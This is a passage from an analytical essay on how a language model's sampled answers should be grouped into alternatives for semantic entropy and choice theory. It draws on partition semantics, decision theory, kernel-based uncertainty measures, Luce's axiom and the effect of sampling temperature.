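AUROC depends only on how a method ranks questions, and semantic entropy reduces each question to a single number, which can be the same for different partitions. Suppose a model answers "Paris", "It's Paris", "Rome" and "It's Rome" with probability 0.25 each. Grouping by city gives two classes of 0.5 and an entropy of 0.69. Grouping by length, with one-word answers separated from sentences, gives the same class probabilities and entropy. Over thousands of questions, grouping by length would presumably predict errors badly, so the results are evidence against partitions that ignore meaning altogether. But they are much weaker evidence about whether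 "a physicist" and "a nuclear physicist" are one alternative or two.

The results also provide little evidence about the class probabilities, which matter most for a theory of choice. On TriviaQA, counting the classes gave an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.83 for semantic entropy. Even the 0.83 came from the 2023 formula, which weights rare and common classes equally. A score can therefore predict errors quite well while measuring the probabilities poorly or not at all. The graded methods do slightly better without using any classes.

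Poor error prediction is equally weak evidence against treating semantic equivalence classes as the outcomes of choice. If GPT-5.4 gives the same wrong answer ten times, semantic entropy is low and doesn't warn of the error, but it still accurately describes the choice, since the model picked the same alternative every time.

Kuhn and colleagues describe meaning as an invariance that is "not present in the model specification". The model computes probabilities for tokens, and a separate judge groups the finished answers by meaning. The model may also represent meanings internally, but the fact that the judge's classes predict errors doesn't establish that it does, or that its divisions would match the judge's.

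Changing the standard of sameness can greatly improve the predictions, which is the clearest sign of the gap. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) replaced the entailment judge with a model they trained to rate two right answers as similar, and a right and a wrong answer as different. For the training data, they sampled several answers to each question from Llama 3.1 8B and had another model mark them against a reference answer. Across 18 combinations of models and question sets, half of them with questions about images, the average AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.610 to 0.726. On TriviaQA it rose from 0.577 to 0.840.

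The two cases used the same answering models and entropy formula and differed only in the partition. If success at predicting errors showed which alternatives a model chooses between, the new classes would have to be closer to these models' alternatives, although none of the models played any part in training the judge.

A defender of semantic classes could reply that the new judge is better at recognising meaning. This reply has some support, because the judge also groups identical wrong answers together, which it could not do if it had learned only to tell true from false. But it was trained on the assumption that all right answers to a question belong in one class. Two right answers can differ in content, for example when one gives a detail that the other omits. They count as the same because both satisfy the question, and whoever wrote the question and its reference answer decided what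 would satisfy it.

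## The view that the purpose of the question decides which answers differ

On a third view, every grouping of answers depends on what someone wants to know, as Hoche and colleagues' did. No grouping is right in itself, and two answers count as the same when the difference between them doesn't matter to the person who asked. The idea comes from linguists and philosophers who study questions, and it is older than language models.

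### Questions as partitions

*Partitioning Logical Space* (Groenendijk and Stokhof, 1990) treats a question as a partition of possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. "Does Mary walk in the garden?" divides the worlds into two classes, those where she does and those where she doesn't. "Who walks in the garden?" gives a finer partition, in which two worlds share a class only if exactly the same people walk in both. With three people, including Mary, there are 2³ = 8 classes, ranging from nobody walking to all three walking. Anyone who can answer the second question can also answer the first, because each of the eight classes lies wholly inside one of the first question's two classes.

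A partition of worlds also sorts answers. Two answers count as the same if they leave open the same classes of worlds. This relation is reflexive, symmetric and transitive, so it always partitions the answers. It also handles the birthplaces in the biographies that caused trouble for the looser rule. If the question is about the city of birth, "in France" leaves Paris and Lyon open, while "in Paris" and "in Lyon" leave one city each, so the three answers form three classes regardless of the order in which they arrive. If the question is about the country, all three leave only France open and form one class.

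### Where am I?

Groenendijk and Stokhof remark that the best answer can depend on what the asker already knows. The linguist Jonathan Ginzburg argued in 1995 that it also depends on the asker's goal. *Questioning to resolve decision problems* (van Rooy 2003) discusses an example. Jill is about to step off a plane in Helsinki, and a flight attendant asks whether she knows where she is. She replies "Helsinki", which satisfies the attendant. If a taxi driver asks her the same question as she steps out of a cab in Helsinki, and she gives the same reply, the driver concludes that she doesn't really know.

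Van Rooy explains the difference through the decision the asker faces. An answer resolves the question if one action is at least as good as any other in every possibility the answer leaves open. Suppose you ask where someone lives, and the possibilities are east Amsterdam, west Amsterdam, east Utrecht and west Utrecht. If your decision depends only on the city, "In Amsterdam" resolves the question. Van Rooy ranks this answer above "In Amsterdam West" because the extra detail doesn't help you decide.

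The same reasoning applies to a model's answers. Suppose a model is unsure where a firm's office is, and gives "Amsterdam West" a probability of 0.25, "the west of Amsterdam" 0.05, "Amsterdam East" 0.30 and "Utrecht West" 0.40.

| What the asker needs | Alternatives | Most probable | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact wording | 4 | "Utrecht West" (0.40) | 1.22 |
| The district, to deliver a parcel | 3 | Utrecht West (0.40) | 1.09 |
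| The city, to catch a train | 2 | Amsterdam (0.60) | 0.67 |
| The country, to fill in a tax form | 1 | the Netherlands (1.00) | 0 |

The courier would say that the model favours Utrecht, and the train passenger would say that it favours Amsterdam. Each would be right about their own menu. Grouping answers by mutual entailment would give everyone the courier's menu.

### What a distinction is worth

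Van Rooy uses a standard measure from decision theory for the value of a question, which is how much better the asker can expect to do by acting after the answer instead of now. One of van Rooy's examples has three equally likely worlds, u, v and w, and three possible actions with these utilities:

| World | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | 4 | −2 | 0 |
| v | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| w | 1 | 4 | 4 |

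Without further information, action 2 is best, with an average of 3. Now suppose the asker can find out whether the world is u. If it is, action 1 gives 4. If it isn't, action 2 gives an average of 5.5. The expected utility rises to (1/3) × 4 + (2/3) × 5.5 = 5, a gain of 2. The same calculation for the other partitions gives:

| Partition | Expected utility | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| u against v and w | 5 | 2 |
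| v against u and w | 4 | 1 |
| w against u and v | 3 | 0 |
| all three separate | 5 | 2 |

Once the asker knows whether the world is u, distinguishing v from w adds no value, because action 2 is at least as good as any other in both v and w. The three partitions with two classes differ in value, so the number of classes is a poor guide to whether a partition suits its purpose.

A finer partition is never worse if getting the information takes no effort or resources. Van Rooy derives this from a theorem David Blackwell published in 1953. By that theorem, one partition is at least as useful as another for every possible decision exactly when it is at least as fine. This gives some support to the string view, since anyone who knows the probability of every string can work out the probabilities for any coarser menu. But the theorem does not show that every fine distinction separates two alternatives.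 When two partitions are equally useful, van Rooy prefers the coarser one.

Some purposes don't partition the worlds at all. Suppose someone who wants an Italian newspaper can walk to the station or to the palace. If both sell it, "at the station" and "at the palace" are both good answers, so the worlds where one is good overlap with the worlds where the other is. Two purposes can also require different partitions, neither of which is finer than the other. Someone who asks who Muhammad Ali is because they want to shake his hand needs someone to point him out, while a quiz contestant needs to know that he was a heavyweight champion, and neither answer is a more detailed version of the other.

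### Which outcomes count as different

Decision theorists face the same problem with outcomes. Their axioms restrict a person's preferences, but to apply them, one must first decide which outcomes are the same. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome showed how much depends on this decision.

Broome's example is Maurice, who would rather stay at home than visit Rome because cities bore him, and would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering because mountains frighten him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because turning down the mountains to stay at home would be cowardly. Maurice's reasons make sense, but his preferences form a cycle, so they seem to violate transitivity. The usual repair splits "home" into two outcomes, home after turning down Rome and home after turning down the mountains. Maurice ranks the first above Rome and the second below mountaineering,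 which removes the cycle.

Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, shows that the same repair works for any cycle. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Splitting A into "A when the alternative is B" and "A when the alternative is C" turns the cycle into an ordinary ranking. Even an investor who cares only about returns but has cyclic preferences among shares in Fiat, Renault and Volkswagen would then count as consistent. If any difference can separate two outcomes, no pattern of choice violates transitivity.

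Broome's solution is to count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. Alternatively, one can treat outcomes without such a difference as separate but require people to be indifferent between them. Either way, someone has to judge which differences justify a preference.

Buchanan and Foster's tests of language models depend on the same kind of judgement. In the reflexivity test, a typical model strongly favoured one of two identical portfolios. This counts as a failure only because an investor has no reason to care about a portfolio's label. If the outcomes were strings, "A" and "B" would be different outcomes, and the model could favour one without failing the test. The independence test also couldn't detect a violation if "A when C is on the list" were a different outcome from "A when C isn't". Buchanan and Foster can find inconsistencies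 because they identify a portfolio by its return and risk, which are what matter to an investor.

The parallel with Broome is inexact because his rule concerns reasons for the chooser's preferences, whereas here the model chooses and a user asks the question. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, argues that the description of a decision should include whatever is relevant to the agent, and that decision theory alone can't determine whether the description is legitimate. This approach is circular for a language model, because a researcher would need to know what matters to the model to draw up the menu, and would need the menu to find that out. Using the user's purpose avoids the circularity, but the menu then reflects what matters to the user.

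Filipović finds a similar circularity in Broome's rule. Suppose Maurice refuses to climb a mountain and would then feel silly watching a documentary about mountains at home. Whether this feeling makes staying at home a different outcome depends on whether it changes the outcome's value, which in turn depends on whether Maurice may reasonably treat it as a difference. Filipović prefers to stop splitting outcomes and accept that axioms such as transitivity apply only in some domains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes another response, which is to use expected utility theory to organise a person's desires and stop using it as a standard that they can fail. This second response is little help to a researcher who wants to know whether a model has consistent preferences.

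### Programs that do the same thing

Computer programs are a good test of this view because their purpose is often clear. One program may add up a list with a loop and another with a built-in function, but a user who only wants the total doesn't care which. *Functional Entropy* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) groups programs that would produce the same outputs for all valid inputs, then calculates the entropy over the groups. For programs that always give the same output for the same input, producing the same outputs is an equivalence relation, since each program has exactly one pattern of behaviour. No algorithm can decide in general whether two programs behave alike, so Bouchard and colleagues prompt a language model to judge each pair.

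They tested five models from OpenAI and Google on 1,711 programming problems, with one main answer and ten further samples for each. The table gives the range of AUROC across the models, using either the entropy or a simple count of the classes:

| Language | Problems | Classes by entailment | Classes by behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 1,055 | 0.50–0.53 (0.74 for one model) | 0.83–0.86 |
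| Java | 386 | 0.48–0.56 | 0.62–0.70 |
| SQL (database queries) | 270 | 0.47–0.58 | 0.67–0.84 |

The entailment classifier put nearly all the programs in one class, so its classes were mostly close to useless. Methods based on behaviour had the highest AUROC in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and language.

This is strong evidence that a partition should fit the task, but part of the gain arises because Bouchard and colleagues also marked the programs by their behaviour, using unit tests or the output of a reference query, so the classes and the marks reflect the same purpose. The class probabilities are less reliable than the AUROC suggests. When Bouchard and colleagues ran the programs, more than 93% of those in a class behaved alike, but the judge had wrongly separated about 10% to 18% of the Python programs from others that did the same thing. For SQL, the upper bound on this error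 was 42% to 45%. These errors did not lower the AUROC, but they split one alternative into several less probable ones.

A programmer may also care about speed as well as behaviour. Two programs can sort a list into the same order at different speeds. They are the same alternative if the list has ten names, but they may not be if it has ten million.

### Stories worth reading twice

Mutual entailment is a poor test of whether two pieces of creative writing differ. Two stories with the same plot but different character names don't entail each other, although few readers would want both. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts two outputs as different only if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, so it treats these two stories as the same.

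Zhang and colleagues labelled 1,100 pairs of outputs themselves and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. The classifier agreed with their labels on 79% of the remaining pairs. They then had each of 20 models available at the time answer 1,100 prompts ten times. The prompts included requests for a riddle or a capital city in Africa. By the classifier's standard, many of the larger models gave very few different answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1.76 per prompt and GPT-4o 2.88, while the much smaller Llama 3.2 1B averaged 6.74.

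They also measured how much a user gains from a series of answers. After each answer, the user asks for another with probability p, which they set to 0.8. An answer i of quality u_i counts only if it starts a new class:

utility = (1 − p)/(1 − p^k) × Σ p^(i−1) u_i, where the sum runs over the answers among the k samples that start a new class

Suppose three answers have qualities 8, 8 and 6. If all three are different, the utility is about 7.5. If the second repeats the first, the utility drops to about 4.9. *NoveltyBench* thus makes both the classes and their value depend on the asker's purpose. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) uses the same classes to evaluate a prompting method meant to make answers more varied.

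But gaining nothing from a second answer is not an equivalence relation. A cook who has read a full recipe gains nothing from an outline of it, while one who has read only the outline gains from the full recipe, so the relation isn't symmetric. It isn't transitive either, because small changes that each give the reader nothing new can add up to a new story. Zhang and colleagues get a partition by sorting the outputs one at a time, as Kuhn and colleagues did, but they compare each new output with a random member of each class, so the result can depend on the members picked as well as on the order of the outputs.

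### Several acceptable answers

In *Variability Need Not Imply Error* (late 2024), Ilia and Aziz questioned the assumption that a model whose answers differ in meaning is likely to be wrong. "What is a date?" has several good answers, because a date can be a fruit, a day in the calendar or a romantic meeting. Suppose five of ten sampled answers describe the day, three the fruit and two the meeting. The semantic entropy is 1.03 nats, although all ten answers are acceptable. If the model instead gave the same nonsensical answer all ten times, the semantic entropy would be zero.

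Ilia and Aziz instead had a judge label each answer as adequate or not, and used the share of adequate answers as a measure of confidence. That share is 1 for the first model and 0 for the second. They tested OPT models with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters on two sets of questions and a task in which the model continues a passage with one word. Their measure predicted errors better than semantic entropy did, for both ambiguous and unambiguous questions.

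However, "adequate" and "inadequate" are too coarse as a list of options. A model that always describes the fruit and one that always describes the calendar day would seem to make the same choice. This is a weakness of the rule that two answers are the same alternative if the difference between them doesn't matter to the asker. A commuter may be indifferent between the train and the bus, but they are still two ways to travel. Broome's second solution preserves this distinction because it keeps the outcomes separate and requires indifference between them.

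A defender of the purpose view can reply that an asker usually has one sense in mind. A child doing homework on calendars would have no use for an answer about fruit. The answers look equally good to the judge because the prompt doesn't reveal which question the user meant. This reply works for ambiguous words, but it doesn't help with a request for any capital city in Africa, where "Nairobi" and "Cairo" are different answers even though they can serve the asker equally well. The rule therefore has to be about differences that could matter for the kind of use the asker has in mind, whether or not the asker likes the two answers equally.

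### As many menus as observers

If the menu depends on the asker's purpose, one model has as many menus as observers, so it seems odd to speak of the model's menu at all. The courier and the train passenger, for example, saw the same four strings but disagreed about which city the model favoured.

Part of the reply is that the observers' different menus summarize the same distribution, so the observers don't disagree about the probabilities. Once a purpose has fixed the classes, the courier and the passenger can both check that Amsterdam's total is 0.60. Even when each purpose separates some answers that the other groups together, the observers can combine their partitions by separating any two answers that either of them would separate. By Blackwell's theorem, the combined partition is at least as useful to each observer as their own.

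An observer also can't choose just any menu. In van Rooy's example, someone who asks only whether the world is w gains nothing, however important they believe the question is. Ordinary choices can be described in several ways too. A survey may record "drive" as one option where a road planner would distinguish between routes, but commuters still choose how to travel.

This reply is a better defence of the probabilities than of the idea that the model makes a choice. Commuters have their own purposes, so a researcher can ask which differences matter to them. If a language model's set of alternatives comes only from the user's purpose, "the model favours Amsterdam" is true of its answers to people who need to know the city, but the model itself may not treat Amsterdam as a single alternative.

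Letting analysts choose the purpose also brings back Broome's problem. An analyst who sees a cycle in a model's choices can look for a purpose that separates the outcomes and removes the cycle. To prevent this, researchers must state the purpose before they see the choices, as Buchanan and Foster in effect did by defining portfolios by return and risk. This is much harder for open questions from the public, where the courier and the train passenger may type the same words.

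## The view that sameness of meaning comes in degrees

On the fourth view, answers can be more or less alike in meaning. For example, "1 October 1998" is closer to "1998" than to "3 March 1998". The previous two views lose this information because they sort answers into classes with sharp boundaries. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) therefore allows the relation between two answers to take any value from 0 to 1. The survey lists four ways to represent meanings: classes, graphs, continuous spaces and the model's own reports of its uncertainty.

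Human judgements give the view some support. In the corpus of *Paraphrasing, textual entailment, and semantic similarity above word level* (2022), annotators found entailment in both directions for only 64% of the sentence pairs they considered paraphrases, in one direction for 28%, and in neither for 8%. Grouping sentences by mutual entailment would therefore put many pairs that people consider paraphrases into different classes.

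### Classes that depend on the order

The main reason to doubt sharp classes is that measured sameness is not transitive, so the classes can depend on the order of the answers. Kuhn and colleagues concede this in an appendix but did not find it a noticeable problem in practice, because most of the matches they inspected were clear-cut.

The problem is easier to see with the looser rule that Farquhar and colleagues used for biographies, which lets a vague answer match a more specific one. Suppose a model gives three answers to a question about a launch date: "1998", "1 October 1998" and "3 March 1998". "1998" matches both dates, but the dates contradict each other. The result depends on which answer comes first:

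| Order of the answers | Classes | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1998, 1 October, 3 March | all three together | 0 |
| 1 October, 1998, 3 March | 1 October with 1998; 3 March | 0.64 |
| 3 March, 1998, 1 October | 3 March with 1998; 1 October | 0.64 |

The last two rows both have classes with probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, so they have the same entropy and are equally good as warnings of a possible error. But they conflict as descriptions of a choice, because October is twice as probable as March in one row and half as probable in the other.

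### Merging along chains

One way to remove the dependence on order is to link every pair of matching answers and put all answers connected by a chain of links into one class. *VISTA* (2026), a method for auditing models that process images and text, does this with mutual entailment. So does Gautam, Riegler and Halvorsen's *HEDGE* (2025), a method for detecting hallucinations in answers about images.

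Under the looser rule, merging along chains always puts the three dates in one class. "1 October 1998" and "3 March 1998" are both linked to "1998", so the two contradictory dates end up together and the entropy is zero. The method is consistent, but the entropy does not reflect the most important disagreement among the dates.

A strict judge of mutual entailment would keep all three answers apart, so no chain would form. But *VISTA*'s prompt tells the judge to ignore differences in detail and focus on each answer's core claim, and a judge that does so might match "1998" with both dates. Gautam and colleagues add a filter to stop contradictory answers from merging. But if the two dates can't share a class, "1998" must join one of them or form its own class, and the answers give no reason to choose October over March.

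Longer chains of synonyms can drift further in meaning. *Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) describes this problem in a graph of Turkish synonyms with 15 million nodes. Its method first lets a word belong to several groups if it overlaps enough with each, then forms sharp groups.

### Kernel Language Entropy

Instead of repairing the classes, Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Language Entropy*, replace them with a matrix of similarities. Their best-performing version works in four steps:

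1. An entailment judge compares each pair of answers in both directions. Entailment counts as 1, neutral as 0.5 and contradiction as 0, and the sum is the strength of the link between the two answers. Paraphrases get 2, "1998" and either full date get 1.5, and the two dates get 0.
2. A formula turns the link strengths into a kernel, a matrix of similarities that also reflects indirect links. The heat kernel is K = exp(−tL), where L = D − W. W holds the link strengths, and D is a diagonal matrix with each answer's total link strength. One can picture heat starting at one answer and spreading along the links for a time t.
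3. The matrix is rescaled so that each of the n diagonal entries equals 1/n. Their sum, the trace, is then 1.
4. The uncertainty score is the von Neumann entropy of the matrix, a measure from quantum theory:

VNE(K) = −Σ λ_i log λ_i

Here the λ_i are the eigenvalues of K, the factors by which K stretches the vectors whose direction it leaves unchanged. They can't be negative and they add up to the trace, so they can be used like probabilities in the formula.

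With the default t of 0.3, the three dates give this matrix:

| | 1998 | 1 October 1998 | 3 March 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1998** | 0.333 | 0.139 | 0.139 |
| **1 October 1998** | 0.139 | 0.333 | 0.028 |
| **3 March 1998** | 0.139 | 0.028 | 0.333 |

The two dates have a small similarity of 0.028 because some heat passes between them through "1998". The eigenvalues are 0.54, 0.31 and 0.15, and the entropy is 0.98 nats whatever the order of the answers. Three answers that all contradict one another would score 1.10 and three paraphrases would score 0.73, so this set falls between the two, as it should. But the paraphrases agree perfectly and still score 0.73, where semantic entropy would be zero, so the score is useful mainly for ranking questions.

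Nikitin and colleagues prove that semantic entropy is a special case of their method, in which the matrix has one block for each class of answers. If a class has m answers with total probability p, every entry in its m × m block is p/m, and all entries outside the blocks are zero. Each block has one eigenvalue of p, and the rest are zero. The von Neumann entropy is then −Σ p log p over the classes, which is semantic entropy. If "1 October 1998" and "1998" form one class and "3 March 1998" another, the eigenvalues are 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the entropy is 0.64 again. Using sharp classes thus amounts to assuming that answers in the same class are completely alike and that answers in different classes have nothing in common.

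*Sentence Entailment in Compositional Distributional Semantics* (2015) had already used such matrices to model degrees of entailment.

Nikitin and colleagues tested twelve models on five sets of questions. The heat kernel had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy in 72% of the 60 combinations, and a mixture of the heat kernel and the class blocks did so in 77%. The advantage was clear for models trained to follow instructions but marginal for the others.

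When Llama 2 70B was asked who introduced the principle of uniformitarianism in geology, all its answers named James Hutton, but some added his nationality, his profession, a date or a definition of the principle. The judge classed only two of the answers as equivalent, so semantic entropy was high even though the name never varied. The gain comes from cases like this one, where the kernel counts partial agreement between answers.

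### Similarity without a kernel

Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, argue that sharp classes work less well as answers get longer. In their test of Llama 3.1 8B on the question set SQuAD, average answer length and the number of classes had a rank correlation of 0.83. If each of ten answers forms its own class, discrete semantic entropy is log 10, or 2.30, whether the answers nearly agree or have nothing in common.

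Their alternative uses the similarities directly:

SNNE = −(1/n) Σ_i log Σ_j exp(f(a_i, a_j)/τ)

Here f is the similarity of two answers, and τ is a scale factor, usually 1, unrelated to the sampling temperature. Suppose there are ten answers, each with a similarity of 1 to itself. The score is −3.12 if all the other similarities are 0.8, and rises to −2.46, indicating more uncertainty, if they are all 0. The entropy of a set of discrete outcomes can't be negative, so the score is not generally such an entropy, although a suitable choice of f makes it equal to discrete semantic entropy.

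Nguyen and colleagues tested six models on five sets of questions. Average AUROC ranged across the models from 0.78 to 0.82 for semantic entropy and from 0.80 to 0.84 for their score. The advantage of their score ranged from 0.01 for Llama 2 7B to 0.04 for Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3-mini, and it was much larger for summaries. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their score achieved 0.64 at identifying poor summaries, and semantic entropy achieved 0.36. For translations, the values were 0.75 and 0.70.

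These results show that degrees of similarity help to predict errors, but they are weaker evidence about meaning than they seem. The "longer" answers to questions averaged only 4 to 5 words, compared with about 2 for Llama 2 7B. More importantly, f was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order. "1 October 1998" and "3 October 1998" share most of their words but contradict each other. Replacing ROUGE-L with an entailment judge lowered the value for summaries from 0.64 to 0.57. The answers to questions were also marked by the words they shared with a reference answer.

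### How much the boundaries cost

Graded methods have kept a modest lead in newer comparisons, such as Wang and Zhang's. Hoche and colleagues make it possible to separate the effect of the boundaries from the effect of the judge, because they tried both kinds of method with two judges:

| Average AUROC | Usual judge | Trained judge |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.610 | 0.726 |
| Kernel Language Entropy (heat kernel) | 0.677 | 0.756 |

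With the better judge, the kernel's lead fell from 0.067 to 0.030, and on TriviaQA it fell from 0.170 to 0.015. Much of the advantage of treating sameness of meaning as a matter of degree seems to come from reducing the effect of a poor judge's errors. If so, the failure of transitivity is partly measurement error, and a better judge would make sharp classes easier to defend.

Some of the difficulty in sorting answers by meaning will remain even with a perfect judge. Farquhar and colleagues point out that long passages express many propositions and may agree on only some of them. Two biographies that share nine facts out of ten are partly the same in meaning, so anyone who sorts them into classes has to decide how much disagreement to tolerate.

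### What the model chose

A description of a choice must identify what was chosen. A similarity matrix doesn't do this, because it measures how far the answers spread without dividing them into alternatives with probabilities.

The eigenvalues add up to 1, but they need not be the probabilities of individual answers. Nikitin and colleagues suggest thinking of each answer as a mixture of pure meanings, by analogy with quantum states. In the example, the vector for the largest eigenvalue, 0.54, combines all three answers, so 0.54 is not the probability of any of them. The vector for 0.31 gives the two dates opposite signs and leaves out "1998", so it represents the contrast between October and March, which nobody could give as an answer.

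Another method gives each answer a share of its neighbours' probability. If the matrix is scaled so that each answer has a similarity of 1 to itself, "1998" gets a total of 0.61 and each full date gets 0.50. These totals add up to 1.61 because the neighbourhoods overlap, so they can't be the probabilities of mutually exclusive options. The vaguest answer also gets the highest total because it resembles both of the others.

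Soft membership is a compromise that restores a proper distribution. *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (2026) divides each answer's weight among several classes according to the answer's similarity to each. If "1998" counts half towards October and half towards March, each date has a probability of 0.5 and the order no longer matters. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (Li and Du, 2026) also uses soft membership to avoid dependence on order.

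But both methods still require a number of classes. The first gets it by cutting a tree of similarities at a chosen threshold, and Li and Du fix it in advance. The list of alternatives therefore still depends on a researcher's setting, even though the boundaries between answers are soft. It is also doubtful that a model that answers "1998" has half chosen October, since its answer leaves the month open.

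### Similar but separate options

Theories of choice offer a better reply, because they can account for similarity while keeping the options separate. In *Elimination by Aspects* (1972), the psychologist Amos Tversky described each option as a set of weighted features, or aspects. The chooser picks an aspect with probability proportional to its weight, eliminates every option that lacks it, and repeats this until one option is left. Aspects that all the remaining options share do not affect the choice.

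Suppose a commuter can take a car, which has one aspect with a weight of 1, or either of two almost identical trains. The trains share an aspect with a weight of 0.9, and each has another of its own with a weight of 0.1. If only one train is running, the commuter takes the car with probability 1/2. If both are running, the weights add up to 2.1, so the probability of taking the car is 1/2.1, or about 0.48, and the probability of taking each train is about 0.26. Luce's rule with equal weights would give all three options 1/3. The second train takes most of its probability from the first because the two are so alike, but a commuter who goes by train still ends up on one particular train.

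Later models keep the same separation. In the nested logit model, which economists developed in the 1970s, similar options have correlated random disturbances, so a new option draws choices mainly from the options similar to it. Near-copies of an answer cause a related problem for researchers who train reward models on human preferences.

For the launch date, this approach would keep "1998", "1 October 1998" and "3 March 1998" as three alternatives and record their similarity separately. Similarity would help predict how the odds shift when an option is added or removed, but it wouldn't determine which answers count as the same. Tversky's rule can supplement a partition of the answers, but it can't produce one because it needs a list of options to start with.

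## Whether choice between groups of strings still obeys Luce's axiom

Once a researcher has sorted the strings into classes, they can treat the classes as the options in a choice. If choice between the strings obeys Luce's choice axiom, choice between the classes does too, as long as the researcher adds or removes only whole classes. The axiom usually fails for the classes when the researcher adds or removes individual strings.

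### From strings to classes

Suppose the strings follow Luce's axiom, with weight v(s) for string s. Give each class the combined weight of its members:

V(c) = Σ v(s), where the sum runs over every string s in c

Now take a menu M that consists of whole classes. An answer belongs to class c if it is any one of c's strings. Only one string can occur at a time, so their probabilities add up:

P(c from M) = Σ v(s) / Σ v(r) = V(c) / Σ V(d)

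The first sum runs over the strings in c, the second over all strings on the menu and the last over all classes on the menu. The second step only regroups the denominator by class, which works because each string belongs to exactly one class. The result is Luce's formula with classes in place of strings. The odds of choosing class c over class d are V(c)/V(d), whatever other classes are on the menu.

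The two-stage version of the axiom also holds for groups of alternatives, as Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove, even if some alternatives have probability zero.

Suppose "dog", "cat" and "feline" each have a weight of 1, and "cat" and "feline" form one class. The odds are 2 to 1 in favour of the cat class over "dog". If we add "goldfish" with a weight of 3, the probability of the cat class drops from 2/3 to 1/3 and the probability of "dog" drops from 1/3 to 1/6, so the odds are still 2 to 1. But if we remove "feline", the odds become even. Removing single wordings preserves the odds between classes only if every class loses the same share of its weight.

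### Near-duplicates

*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) uses the words "dog", "cat" and "feline" to argue that Luce's axiom is wrong for people's choices between texts. Each word is a guess at someone's favourite pet, and people are equally likely to prefer dogs or cats. With equal weights, Luce's rule gives "dog" and "cat" a probability of 1/2 each. Adding "feline" lowers "dog" to 1/3, although people's preferences haven't changed. A sensible model would keep "dog" at 1/2 and give the other two words 1/4 each.

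The economist Gérard Debreu raised this objection in 1960, in a review of Luce's book. His example was a choice between a Debussy quartet and a Beethoven symphony under two different conductors. The better-known version, which Blavatskyy (2023) restates, starts with a choice between a car and a blue bus. Adding an otherwise identical red bus should leave the probability of choosing the car unchanged and halve that of choosing the blue bus.

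Under Luce's rule, a class containing both buses still gains weight when the second bus is added, so grouping them does not solve the problem. The class's weight would have to stay the same however many of its members are available.

When a model answers an open question, by contrast, its probabilities already cover every string. If half the people in its training data answered "dog" and the other half answered "cat" or "feline", a well-trained model would give "dog" a probability of 0.5 and divide the other 0.5 between "cat" and "feline". Having two words for cats would then give cats no advantage. The number of wordings matters when a wording is removed or the temperature changes.

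### The bonus for many wordings

In softmax, the weight of a string is exp(u(s)/τ), where u(s) is its utility and τ is the temperature. To describe the classes by softmax as well, each class needs a utility U(c) for which exp(U(c)/τ) equals V(c). Taking logarithms and multiplying by τ gives

U(c) = τ log Σ exp(u(s)/τ), where the sum runs over every string s in c

If the class has n wordings that all have utility u, the sum is n exp(u/τ), and the formula becomes

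U(c) = u + τ log n

Having n equally good wordings therefore adds τ log n to the utility of a class. At temperature 1, the increase is 0.69 for two wordings and 1.79 for six. If the wordings are not equally good, the utility of the class lies between that of its best wording and that value plus τ log n. As the temperature falls towards zero, the utility of the class approaches that of its best wording.

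The random utility form of softmax explains the bonus. Each wording's total is its score plus its own random disturbance, and a class is chosen if any of its wordings has the largest total, so a class with more wordings has more chances. A result in McFadden's *Modeling the Choice of Residential Location* implies that the logarithm of the sum is, up to a constant, the expected largest total in the class.

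### How temperature can reverse a choice

Suppose a model answers with a single token. Answer A has one wording, with a probability of 0.4, and answer B has six wordings, with 0.1 each. Changing the temperature gives:

| Temperature | A's only wording | Each wording of B | Total for A | Total for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 25% | 75% |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.100 | 40% | 60% |
| 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.083 | 50% | 50% |
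| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.045 | 73% | 27% |

Class B is more probable at temperature 1 and class A at 0.5, although the ranking of individual strings is the same at both temperatures. A's wording is always the most probable string, and its utility exceeds that of each wording of B by log 4, or 1.39. B's bonus is τ log 6, which is 1.79 at temperature 1 but only 0.90 at 0.5. The two classes are equally probable when this bonus equals the utility difference of log 4, which happens at a temperature of log 4/log 6, or about 0.77.

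Luce's axiom holds for the classes at each of these temperatures. But the utilities of the classes change with temperature, while those of the strings stay the same. A claim that the model prefers class B to class A is therefore incomplete without a temperature.

Longer answers are less predictable because temperature acts on each token separately. Suppose a model answers "Rome" with probability 0.4 and opens with "It" with probability 0.6, followed by "'s Paris" or "is Paris" with equal probability. The three strings have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. At temperature 0.5, the probability of opening with "It" rises to 0.69 and the two continuations remain equally likely, so the strings have probabilities of 0.31, 0.35 and 0.35.

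"Rome" was the most probable string and is now the least probable. Lowering the temperature also raised the probability of the class with more wordings, whereas it lowered that class's probability in the single-token example. The formula τ log n assumes one softmax over whole answers. For longer answers, it is guaranteed to hold only at temperature 1, where the logarithm of a string's probability can serve as the string's utility.

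### Nested logit

McFadden faced the problem of near-duplicates in housing. Someone who chooses a community to live in is also choosing among thousands of dwellings, and those in the same community have much in common. In a nested logit model, a softmax at temperature 1 governs the choice between communities, and the utility of a community is

U(c) = (1 − σ) log Σ exp(u(s)/(1 − σ))

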